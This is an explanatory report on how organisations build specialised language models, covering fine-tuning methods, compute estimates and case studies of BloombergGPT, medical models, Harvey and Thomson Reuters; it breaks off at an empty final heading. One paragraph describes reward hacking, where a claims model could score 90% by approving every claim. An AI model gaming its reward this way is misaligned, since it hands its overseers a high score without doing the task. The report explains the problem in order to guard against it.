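# Specialised AI models built outside the frontier labs, and the spread of model-building skill

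## What does it take to build a specialised AI model?

Developers train or adapt a specialised AI model to do well in one field, such as law or medicine, or on one kind of task, such as writing code. Most of these models are language models, which use a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to calculate from a stretch of text the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts these numbers to improve the predictions.

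The most capable general models come from a few frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and no hospital, university or ordinary software company can match their spending on training. Organisations outside these labs can build a specialised model more cheaply by adapting an open-weight model, which then serves as their base model. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model's trained parameters, though its training data usually isn't available. Thomson Reuters and Harvey, which both sell AI tools to lawyers, are among the companies now building specialised models.

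Suppose an insurer wants a model to extract the date, cause and cost of each loss from its claims, check these details against the policy and draft a recommendation for a human handler. Its options range from an afternoon's work to a project that only a few organisations in the world could fund.

### Prompting and retrieval

The cheapest option is to write better instructions. An employee who knows claims describes the task and pastes in a few good worked examples for the model to follow. The model itself doesn't change, and the effect lasts only for that request. The insurer needs access to somebody's model but no machines of its own. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build*, a 2026 newsletter issue that also promotes an industry conference, reports that this approach tends to reach its limits when each change to the prompt fixes one failure and causes another, or when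 the provider alters or retires the model.

Retrieval adds a search step, in which software looks up the relevant policy clauses and places them in the prompt beside the claim. The model's parameters still do not change, so the insurer can correct an outdated clause by replacing a document. Retrieval requires a well-kept document collection and ordinary software engineers. It supplies facts but does little to improve the model's judgement. If the model misapplies the right clause even when it is in the prompt, the insurer has to change the model.

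### Fine-tuning on examples

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. Say the insurer has 20,000 old claims, each with a recommendation by an experienced handler. For each one, the training software measures how improbable the model found the handler's text. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, gives the loss (the quantity that training reduces) in a form that comes to this:

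loss = −(1/|R|) × Σ log p(token | all the text before it)

R is the set of token positions in the answer, |R| is their number, and the sum runs over those positions only. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum; one at 0.01 adds 4.6. The software works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, adjusts the parameters to lower it, and moves on to the next batch. Leaving the claim out of the loss saves little computing, because the model must still process it. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the researcher Nathan Lambert's online RLHF Book, points out that the loss is the same one that trained the base model, though the data and settings differ.

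How many parameters to train is a separate decision. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains very few. One weight matrix in a mid-sized model might have 4096 rows and 4096 columns, or 16.8 million parameters. LoRA freezes this matrix, W, and trains two thin matrices, B with 4096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4096 columns. The number 16 is called the rank. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. B and A hold 65,536 parameters each, so together they hold 131,072, or 0.78% as many as W. Adding BA can change every entry of W, but only in patterns that B's 16 columns and A's 16 rows can produce.

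Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *LoRA*, on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a task takes only simple changes of this kind. They set B to zero at the start so that training begins from exactly the base model. After training, the user can add BA into W, so the adapted model runs no slower than the base model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. In one configuration, the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An insurer could keep one base model and a separate adapter each for motor, household and travel claims.

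Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, so the computer must hold a gradient and running averages for each one, often at higher precision than the parameters themselves. Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers a fine-tuning service, estimates in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. Full fine-tuning also requires people who can spread a training job over many chips.

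The amount of data mostly determines whether full fine-tuning is worth the extra expense. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that the adapters covered all the model's layers (Hu and colleagues had adapted only some) and that the engineers raised the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, about tenfold. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, found similar results on a clinical note-writing task. With 30,000 examples, adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning, while those of ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind. The insurer would probably lose little by using LoRA on 20,000 claims, but it might lose more on several hundred thousand long worked solutions, since a rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 13% in a larger Thinking Machines experiment, reported in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025).

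### Preferences, rewards and teachers

Worked examples are only one source of instruction, and all the others work with LoRA too. Handlers can often tell which of two draft letters is better without being able to write the ideal one. Preference training uses such pairs. The older method trains a separate reward model to predict people's choices and then optimises the language model against it. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model. In plain notation, the loss that Lambert sets out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* is:

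loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. At first the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Its weakness is that it depends only on this gap, so training can make both answers less likely as long as the worse one drops faster, and text that nobody has rated may become more likely instead.

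Reinforcement learning needs no model answers at all, only a way to score attempts. For a claim with a known settlement, the score might be 1 if the model computes the right amount and 0 if it does not. One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Lambert, in *Language model reinforcement learning at a glance*, gives the comparison as:

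advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, and each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable. If all eight fail, no attempt scores above the average and the model learns nothing, which is why reinforcement learning works only on tasks that the base model can already do some of the time. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Where answers are not simply right or wrong, builders can score them against a rubric, a list of written criteria, as the publisher Manning explains in its outline of a textbook chapter.

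Thinking Machines estimates that a single score at the end of a long attempt provides roughly one bit of information. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each therefore yields about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to hold that information. In the company's experiments, rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning when training on such scores.

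Distillation gets far more out of each attempt by training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, teacher. In the simple form the teacher writes answers and the student undergoes supervised fine-tuning on them. The drawback is that the student sees only situations that the teacher gets into, and after an early mistake of its own it is on unfamiliar ground. On-policy distillation has the student write the answer and the teacher grade every token of it, with this penalty:

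penalty = log p(token under the student) − log p(token under the teacher)

On-policy distillation heavily penalises the student model for choosing tokens to which it assigns a high probability and the teacher model assigns a low one. Thinking Machines cites figures from the developers of Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models, in which reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours to reach 67.6% on a mathematics competition, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 chip-hours. The method requires a teacher that can already do the job, so it won't work if no existing model handles the insurer's claims well. The builder must also be able to read the teacher's token probabilities.

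### Continued pre-training and catastrophic forgetting

The insurer may suspect that the model does not know enough about insurance. In that case, it can use continued pre-training, which trains the base model further on next-word prediction, using text from the field such as manuals, correspondence and court rulings. Every token counts towards the loss and nobody has to label anything, but the method needs a lot of clean text.

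An experiment by Thinking Machines shows a drawback of training a model on specialised material. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that already followed instructions well, on the company's internal documents. They then tested how well it knew the documents and, with a standard benchmark, how well it followed instructions.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
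|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% general chat | 36% | 79% |
| Same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The second row is a case of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of existing abilities when a model trains on new material. Mixing in ordinary conversation reduced the loss, but no mixture prevented it. Further training with the original model as the teacher then restored most of the lost ability while keeping the new knowledge. LoRA offers partial protection at best. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* finds that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but in the Thinking Machines experiment the LoRA version learned less from the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

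These results come from one small model and one company's files, so the exact percentages will not carry over to an insurer. But even the best version answered fewer than half the questions about the documents. A firm that mainly wants its model to know what its policies contain has good reason to try retrieval first.

### Training from scratch

The last option begins with random parameters and uses no base model. Its price is easiest to see with a rule of thumb from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

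training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A FLOP, the unit of training compute, is one arithmetic operation. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into the model's prediction, and about four go into computing the correction. LoRA skips most of the work of computing corrections for the frozen weights, so it needs only slightly more than two-thirds as much compute.

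The insurer's 20,000 claims, at 5,000 tokens each, total 100 million tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on them once takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 80 minutes on hardware that sustains a million billion operations a second, which a few data-centre chips can do. Continued pre-training on a billion tokens would take about 13 hours on the same hardware. According to Thinking Machines, leading models have more than a trillion parameters and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Training a trillion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take the insurer's hardware about 1,900 years.

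The rule is rough. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) still uses it but warns that actual compute varies with the implementation. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed. Long documents increase it, because the rule leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this omitted work equals the counted work at about 49,000 tokens in a model whose internal vectors are 4096 numbers long. A disputed claim with its attachments could well reach that length. The rule also leaves out failed runs and, in reinforcement learning, the compute used to generate the attempts.

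Training a small model from scratch can make sense for a company with a lot of unusual data. Gradient Flow describes how Datadog, which monitors companies' computer systems, trained a forecasting model with up to 2.5 billion parameters on its own time-stamped measurements. Datadog had an enormous supply of these measurements, which are unlike anything in a general language model's training data, and the model did better when Datadog left out public datasets entirely. An insurer's claims are mostly letters and forms in ordinary language, so an insurer that started from scratch would be paying to recreate language abilities it could have downloaded in an existing model.

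### The know-how that no formula supplies

These loss functions are all public, and most fit in a few lines of code. Lambert considers the choice of preference algorithm far less important than the base model and the data. The insurer's first problem would be its data. Its old files contain handlers' mistakes, policy terms that no longer apply and settlements that reflect a negotiation more than the merits of the claim, and the model would learn all of these from fine-tuning. Floods and frauds may be too rare in the files for it to learn anything about them. Someone who understands claims has to decide which files to drop or correct and what new data to collect.

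The insurer also needs evaluations that test the model both on claims kept out of training and on abilities the insurer did not set out to change. Without the second kind of test, it would not detect catastrophic forgetting. If Thinking Machines had tested its model only on the company's documents, the rise from 18% to 43% would have looked like a plain success.

Rewards need the same scrutiny. If the insurer rewards agreement with past decisions, and handlers approved nine claims in ten, a model can score 90% by approving everything. Raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. A better reward might score the amount, the clause cited and the evidence separately, but someone first has to foresee the shortcut or notice it in the model's answers.

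Training runs can also produce poor models. According to the Thinking Machines documentation, a common mistake is to switch to LoRA but keep the learning rate from full fine-tuning, which is far too low for LoRA. Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT* warns that a model can reach nearly zero loss on its training data and still fail, because one wrong decision may spoil an entire answer. It recommends testing in turn whether the adapter is too small, whether the data misses the cases that fail and whether the learning rate is wrong, before paying for full fine-tuning. Software now automates parts of this work, but the team still has to know what a good result would look like.

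### Access, adaptation skill and frontier building

Access to a strong model's weights, skill in adapting a model, and the ability to build a frontier model are different things, though people often confuse them. Access to an open-weight model takes a download and enough hardware to run it, so a hospital can have it without employing anyone who could fine-tune a model. Adapting a model takes the craft described above, which a small team can acquire. Building a frontier model takes that craft as well as enormous computing power, data and engineering, so a firm that is excellent at adaptation still depends on whoever trains the next base model.

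Direct preference optimisation (DPO) made it cheaper and simpler to experiment with post-training, which is all the later training that shapes how a model behaves and performs tasks. Training data written by other models did the same, and Lambert notes in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* that it let in people who could not afford human-written data. But in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University in November, Lambert (2026) argued that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes. Lambert showed estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pre-training shrank from 67% to 7%.

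Part of the reason is the length of the tasks. At Microsoft AI, which Lambert does not place at the frontier, the median attempt at a software-engineering problem during training lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns, and one run produced a million attempts in a day, across all kinds of problem. The insurer's 80-minute run on old claims is also post-training, so having post-trained a model is very weak evidence that an organisation could build one.

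## Why did general models overtake the first specialised ones?

In March 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, described a language model it had trained from scratch for finance. OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model, the same month. By that summer GPT-4 was beating Bloomberg's model on most of the financial tasks where researchers had compared the two. General models also overtook specialised ones in medicine later that year and in law by 2025.

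### BloombergGPT

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) presents a model with 50.6 billion parameters. Bloomberg had gathered 363 billion tokens of financial text, and the team added 345 billion tokens of general text so the model would keep its ordinary language abilities. They trained it on 512 chips for about 53 days and stopped after 569 billion tokens, when its predictions on held-out text were no longer improving. *FinGPT* (2023), which presents an open-source alternative, puts the training cost at $2.67 million.

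The Bloomberg team gave BloombergGPT and three open general models the same plain prompts. On five public financial tasks, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5, while the next best, BLOOM, averaged 54.4 despite having 3.5 times as many parameters. On Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, BloombergGPT scored 62.5 and the runner-up 35.8. Financial training had clearly helped among models of roughly that generation. But the team ran none of OpenAI's models on the financial tests, and GPT-3 had already scored 43.9 to BloombergGPT's 39.2 on a general exam covering 57 subjects.

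Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) filled the gap in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, using the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 OpenAI offered in July 2023. They also included small models that other researchers had trained for one task each. The last row below gives accuracy, and the others give F1, a score that falls when a model misses right answers or adds wrong ones.

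| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Multi-step questions about company reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT by the most on judging the sentiment of financial news and on answering questions about company reports, which take arithmetic over tables. BloombergGPT kept a small lead only in finding names. The small models beat both on two tasks, and the one that found names used an older statistical method. Its success depended on training examples that closely resembled the test. When it was trained on general news instead, its score fell from 83 to 17.

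Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's figures from Bloomberg's paper, which used its own random splits of the two sentiment datasets, so the test questions were probably not identical. That could matter for a gap of four points but hardly for one of 35. A bigger problem is that OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size or training data. Li and colleagues suggest that size explains GPT-4's lead, but better post-training would produce the same results, and so would training data that happened to include the test questions.

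### Two kinds of medical comparison

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model, PaLM 2, for medicine. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4, with five worked examples in its prompt, scored 81.4%. In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing the model (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*).

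The Medprompt method first builds a library of worked examples. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for a set of training questions, and the software keeps only the reasoning that led to the right answer. For each new question, the software finds the five most similar questions in the library and adds them to the prompt with their reasoning. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer is used. The written reasoning helped most, adding 3.4 points. GPT-4's own explanations also worked better as examples than those clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2 (86.9% against 83.8%, in a simpler set-up).

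The team set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end to check that it had not tuned its prompts to the test, and GPT-4 did slightly better on that fifth than on the rest. The method contains nothing specific to medicine, and it improved on plain prompting by 7.1 points across the medical tests and by 7.3 across exams in law, accounting, nursing and other subjects.

Medprompt matched or beat Med-PaLM 2 on all nine datasets, though on two the difference was 0.2 points or less. All the questions were multiple choice, and Nori and colleagues warn against reading the scores as evidence of usefulness in a clinic. They worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, with one co-author at OpenAI, and they were testing a competitor's model. The two systems also differed in base model (GPT-4 versus PaLM 2) as well as in method (prompting versus medical training), so the comparison cannot isolate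 the effect of medical training on PaLM 2.

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their base models to test whether the medical training had helped. Most of the medical models' developers had continued pre-training the base model on biomedical papers. For each model, the researchers chose the best of up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples, because a prompt that suits one model can handicap another. They counted a win only where the difference was statistically significant. With three examples in the prompt, the medical model beat its base in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. Only one of the seven, BioMistral-7B, consistently improved on its base, and both models scored fairly poorly.

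An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), covered ten models and added questions about real clinical notes. On those questions, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons with their general counterparts and lost 56.7%. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the task being tested, the medical ones scored 1.6 points higher on exam-style questions and no better on the clinical-note questions.

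Surprisingly, extra medical text can make a model worse at medicine. Catastrophic forgetting may be part of the reason, if the training eroded the model's ability to follow a prompt or reason through a case. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found another possible cause in UltraMedical, a medical version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. UltraMedical was worse at interpreting medical jargon than its general counterpart, and more overconfident about it. Fine-tuning had put too much weight on the components that react to particular terms, without reorganising the model's knowledge. This result comes from one small model, and I don't expect every medical model to fail in the same way.

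### Harvey's custom legal model

Harvey first tried two cheaper options, retrieval and fine-tuning through OpenAI's public service. According to OpenAI's customer story *Harvey*, neither worked well enough for case-law research, in which a lawyer looks for support for an argument. Harvey and OpenAI therefore trained a custom version of GPT-4, first on Delaware cases and then on all US case law, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens. LawNext (2024) reported that by May 2024 Harvey had joined this model to a case-law search system. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, said the most complex custom projects, such as one on tax with the accounting firm PwC, could cost more than $5 million.

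Lawyers at ten large firms preferred the custom model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. Weinberg said this was usually because the custom model's answers were longer and more complete. OpenAI does not say how many questions the lawyers were given or whether GPT-4 could also search the cases, so some of the preference may be due to the search system rather than the training.

In August 2024, Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) set out a broader test, with tasks modelled on the work that lawyers bill to clients. Graders add points for everything a good answer must contain, subtract points for faults such as invented sources, and divide the total by the points available. Harvey's own models scored 74%, while the general models of the time scored about 60%, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026). That autumn, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which works through a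 problem at length before answering, scored higher than the other general models but lower than Harvey's.

Harvey's original system had lost its lead by the following spring. On 13 May 2025, Harvey (2025) announced that seven models, three of them from OpenAI's competitors, outperformed that system once its engineers had integrated them into the product. Harvey added models from Anthropic and Google and began routing each task to the model that suited it best. Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey's BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 89.2% on BigLaw Bench that August.

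Harvey's announcement does not mention the case-law model. *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, from the investment-research firm Sacra, says that Harvey scrapped its custom model because reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten it. This explanation fits the timing and Harvey's change of strategy, but BigLaw Bench is weak evidence about case-law research, which made up only 8.5% of its litigation tasks. In OpenAI's customer story, Harvey's co-founder Gabriel Pereyra had advised other founders to pick problems hard enough that better models would not solve them as a side effect, yet better models turned out to handle much of legal reasoning.

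### The argument from scale

In all of these cases, specialised training raises a base model's score, but the adapted model then stops improving while frontier labs, which spend far more than any one customer could, keep improving the general models. If the training adds g points and general models gain r points a year, the lead lasts about g / r years. Harvey's lead was 14 points in August 2024, and the best general scores rose by about 29 points over the next year, so by this estimate the lead would last just under six months. Harvey could have repeated the training on a newer base model, but it would have had to pay again, with less room left for improvement.

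*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) shows the same pattern in finance. At finding errors in financial documents, the finance model Dianjin-R1-7B scored 15.8, against 9.9 for the Qwen2.5 model it came from. Qwen3-8B, a general model from the next generation, scored 40.0. Qwen3-8B is hardly any larger than Dianjin-R1-7B and won because it was better trained, so "scale" is a slightly misleading name for the argument.

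The first of the argument's three assumptions is that general training data already cover the field, which was largely true for medicine and law. The general half of BloombergGPT's training text came from widely used public datasets and included about 21 billion tokens of biomedical papers and 11 billion of US legal text, slightly more than Harvey and OpenAI later added to GPT-4. Even the financial half was only partly exclusive to Bloomberg, since about 82% of it came from the web. Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis made up only 0.7% of the whole training set.

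Specialised training helps more where general training data is thin. BloombergGPT's advantage in predicting text was greatest on company filings, which are public but mostly in PDFs that the standard datasets left out. It also led, by 64.8 to 58.8, at matching company names to stock tickers. In law, Weinberg told LawNext, the steps a lawyer goes through when first reading a merger agreement are not written down anywhere public, which is why almost half of Harvey's 120 employees were lawyers.

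The second requirement is that the base model keeps improving at the task. So far it usually has. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), a study of German-language medicine, even the weakest of the newer base models beat BioMistral on three of four tests. But continued pre-training on medical text still consistently improved those newer models.

Finally, prompting depends on what the model has already learned. Medprompt worked because GPT-4 had learned a great deal of medicine. If the base model has not learned the material, a prompt can supply only what fits in it, and fine-tuning may come too late to make up the difference. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared models trained on a field's text only during fine-tuning with models also trained on it during pre-training, as a few per cent of the mixture. At 5%, training repeated the field's text about 33 times.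 Including the text early improved performance in the field more than adding parameters or general text did, and it reduced forgetting. This supports Bloomberg's decision to mix in its own data from the start, though only an organisation that does its own pre-training can do the same.

### Weather and other data that are not text

The argument is weakest where the task has little to do with language. Google DeepMind researchers described GraphCast, a weather model, in *Science* in November 2023. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, on a global grid with points about 28 kilometres apart, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast to ten days. GraphCast learned from 39 years of reconstructed weather and has about 37 million parameters, fewer than a thousandth of BloombergGPT's.

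GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. Its success did not depend on secret data, because the data were public. A language model cannot learn to calculate the next state of the atmosphere from hundreds of millions of numbers by training on text about the weather. GraphCast came from a company that also trains frontier models, but the European Centre, a public body, put its own machine-learning model into daily operation in February 2025.

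One case in medicine is less clear-cut. *MEDSYN* (2026) tested models on complex clinical cases that combine text with images and other evidence. In cardiology and respiratory medicine, medical models averaged 64.1%, proprietary general models 60.0%, and open general models with ten times the parameters 46.2%. The researchers suspect that medical training helped the models connect the shape of a heart trace with what the heart is doing. But this was the medical models' best result among eight specialties, and the proprietary models performed more evenly across them.

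### Repeats on newer models

Medicine has had the most thorough retest. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and reported in May that recent medical models almost always outperformed their general counterparts. Jeong and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, but they tested different models. Warner and colleagues left out most older medical models as badly outdated, and they see the newer results as a sign of what medical post-training can do.

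General models from the frontier labs still led. On open-ended tasks, GPT-5.2 had a win rate (how often a model beats the others) of 0.64. The best medical model, Baichuan M3, came third with 0.57, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On tasks with checkable answers, it came eighth, just behind a general Qwen3 model of the same size. The gap can be small in a single specialty. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), Google's medical model, MedGemma, averaged 78.5%, and its general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 80.2%.

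Rankings also depend on who is judging. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts ranked OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for clinicians, first on questions from actual practice. The paper also cites a study in which general models beat such tools on benchmarks. These tools combine a model with search, so neither result isolates the effect of training.

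In finance, nobody outside Bloomberg can repeat the original comparison, because the company never released BloombergGPT. Developers of newer finance models report better results against general models. In July 2025 *FEVO* (2025) described a 32-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4o and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on most of its financial tests, and *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) claimed a similar advantage over the general Qwen3 models. Both teams chose which models to compare against, and GPT-4o was already more than a year old. Dianjin-R1-7B's poor result is evidence against such an advantage, but the model is small and its training had not covered that kind of task.

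Harvey has kept running BigLaw Bench on new general models, and Fortune (2026) reported a score of 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in May. These scores show how much general models have improved since 2024, but not what legal training would add to a newer base model. Harvey has since returned to that question by post-training a model called Tenet.

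## What are companies building now, and how well does it work?

Harvey dropped its custom GPT-4 after general models overtook it, then resumed training once open-weight models had improved. In Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, a speaker from Harvey says that new pre-trained models used to match the gains from post-training too quickly, but that open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 are now competitive. Thomson Reuters, Harvey's rival in legal software, is also training open-weight models and has published far more detail about how it trains them.

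### Thomson

Thomson Reuters began with commercial models and simple LoRA fine-tuning. The models got better at the targeted tasks and worse at others, according to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026), which draws on an interview with the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron. The company then decided to retrain every parameter of an open-weight model.

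*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues) describes the result. The base model was Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. It had already been post-trained to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. The team wanted to keep those abilities, which next-word training on legal text tends to erode.

In the first stage, which was unrelated to law, the team worked with Imperial College London to change how the model answers contested political questions. They recorded its internal activations on prompts that drew out the unwanted behaviour and on neutral prompts, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They then edited the weights so that the model's layers wrote less along that direction, choosing the edit that they estimated would disturb other outputs least. Next, they used DPO, a form of preference training,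 with answers that experts and other models had rewritten to fit a publicly drafted set of principles. This took only 210 chip-hours. In the team's tracking tests, which were mostly short tasks, general ability stayed within a point of its starting level. On a benchmark of long legal assignments, however, the model's score fell from 70.6 to 56.3, and the team had to recover that loss in later stages.

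Continued pre-training came next. Thomson Reuters and DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, started with more than 19 trillion tokens of public and proprietary text and kept 200 billion. About a third was proprietary documents, a third was synthetic text made from those documents, and a third was general material to preserve existing abilities. To make the synthetic text, a model rewrote dense documents to read more like lessons. One court opinion, on whether prisoners can use habeas corpus to challenge a transfer between prisons, became a case study that set out the legal questions, worked through the analysis and ended with questions and answers.

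Mixing in general text was not enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting, as Thinking Machines also found in its much smaller experiment. The team tried LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs. Each reduced forgetting, but also reduced learning about the field by about as much. After post-training, none of these versions beat a model that had skipped continued pre-training.

Model merging solved the problem. The team averaged the weights from before and after continued pre-training:

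merged weights = (1 − m) × weights before + m × weights after

They tried values of m from 0.1 to 1 after runs of different lengths and learning rates. The best results came from training hard and then keeping a small share of the change. After the same amount of post-training, these merged models beat the model without continued pre-training on both legal and general tests. The result gives some support to companies that think their private text is worth training on, but it also suggests that a firm could buy the data and chips, skip the merge and gain nothing.

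Chen and colleagues left out a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning, because it made the model forget quickly even on a broad mixture of examples. They used two stages of DPO, with a modified loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ r(better) − r(worse) ] ) + α × fine-tuning loss on the better answer

Here r is log(p / p₀), the log ratio in ordinary DPO, averaged over an answer's tokens. Averaging keeps an answer's length from affecting the comparison. The last term stops the better answer from becoming less likely, which can happen in ordinary DPO. The team set α high for tasks with one correct answer and low or at zero for tasks with many acceptable answers.

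Many of the preference pairs came from the company's own documents. A model wrote a question that a passage from these documents answered. The model in training then attempted the question without seeing the passage, while a second model that could see it gave one hint at a time, which was to continue, add a point, fix a mistake or stop. The hints drew on an expert's text, but the reasoning stayed close to what the model in training would write by itself. A judge who could also see the passage then picked a better and a worse answer from several candidates.

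### Rewards for legal research

Reinforcement learning also had two stages. The first trained the model on single steps, such as planning a search or summarising a retrieved document, and on questions that experts had written to resemble their everyday use of AI. In the second, the model worked on whole research assignments using Thomson Reuters' search tools.

A research report has no single right answer, so the team built the reward from several parts. To score factual support, software split each report into claims and checked each one against the documents cited in the same paragraph. A supported claim scored 1, a partly supported claim 0.5, a claim without a citation 0.1, a claim with an irrelevant citation 0.05, and a claim that its source contradicted 0. An irrelevant citation scored lower than no citation, so the model gained nothing by adding references at random. During training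 of the small version of Thomson, the share of supported claims rose from 47% to 65%, and the share without citations fell from 13% to about 1%. The share that the sources contradicted hardly changed.

Both Thomson Reuters and Harvey used group sequence policy optimisation, a variant of group relative policy optimisation. Research assignments vary a great deal in length, so the chips would stand idle if every update had to wait for the slowest attempt. Asynchronous training lets attempts and updates run at the same time. Some attempts then come from a slightly out-of-date version of the model (up to five versions behind, in Thomson's case), and the software corrects for this with a weight:

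weight = ( p(attempt) under the current model / p(attempt) under the version that wrote it )^(1 / number of tokens)

The exponent keeps a long attempt from outweighing every other attempt in the batch. If the current model makes each token of a 1,000-token attempt 1% more probable, the ratio is about 21,000 without the exponent and 1.01 with it.

Like many products in this field, CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' assistant for lawyers, now does research in several steps. Its research harness divides them among a planner, several researchers and a report writer. It is hard to tell how much each contributes to a good report, so the team simplified training by having a single agent do everything. When they put the trained model back into the full harness, its factual-support score rose from 0.62 to 0.80 and its completeness score from 0.71 to 0.79, but its reports became slightly less concise.

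### What Thomson cost

The final run took about three weeks and 87,842 chip-hours, and the team never had more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Reinforcement learning used 57% of the chip-hours, continued pre-training 41%, and the two preference stages about 1%. Chen and colleagues put the cost at under $450,000, or roughly $5 a chip-hour.

The whole effort cost about $40 million. Lorica reports that this covered two years of staff and infrastructure, with a core team of about 30 scientists and engineers, some of whom joined when Thomson Reuters bought the start-up Safe Sign. The final run accounted for about 1% of the total. Most of the rest went on research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. This model took three months from the first experiments with its base model, and the team expects later models to take less time.

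Chen and colleagues estimate the training compute at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, but this may be too high. At six FLOPs per active parameter per token, one pass over 200 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a twelfth of their estimate for that stage. They multiply the chips' peak speed by an estimated 85% utilisation, which is very high for a model of this kind. Even their total estimate is less than a hundredth of the compute needed to train a trillion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens.

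### How good Thomson is

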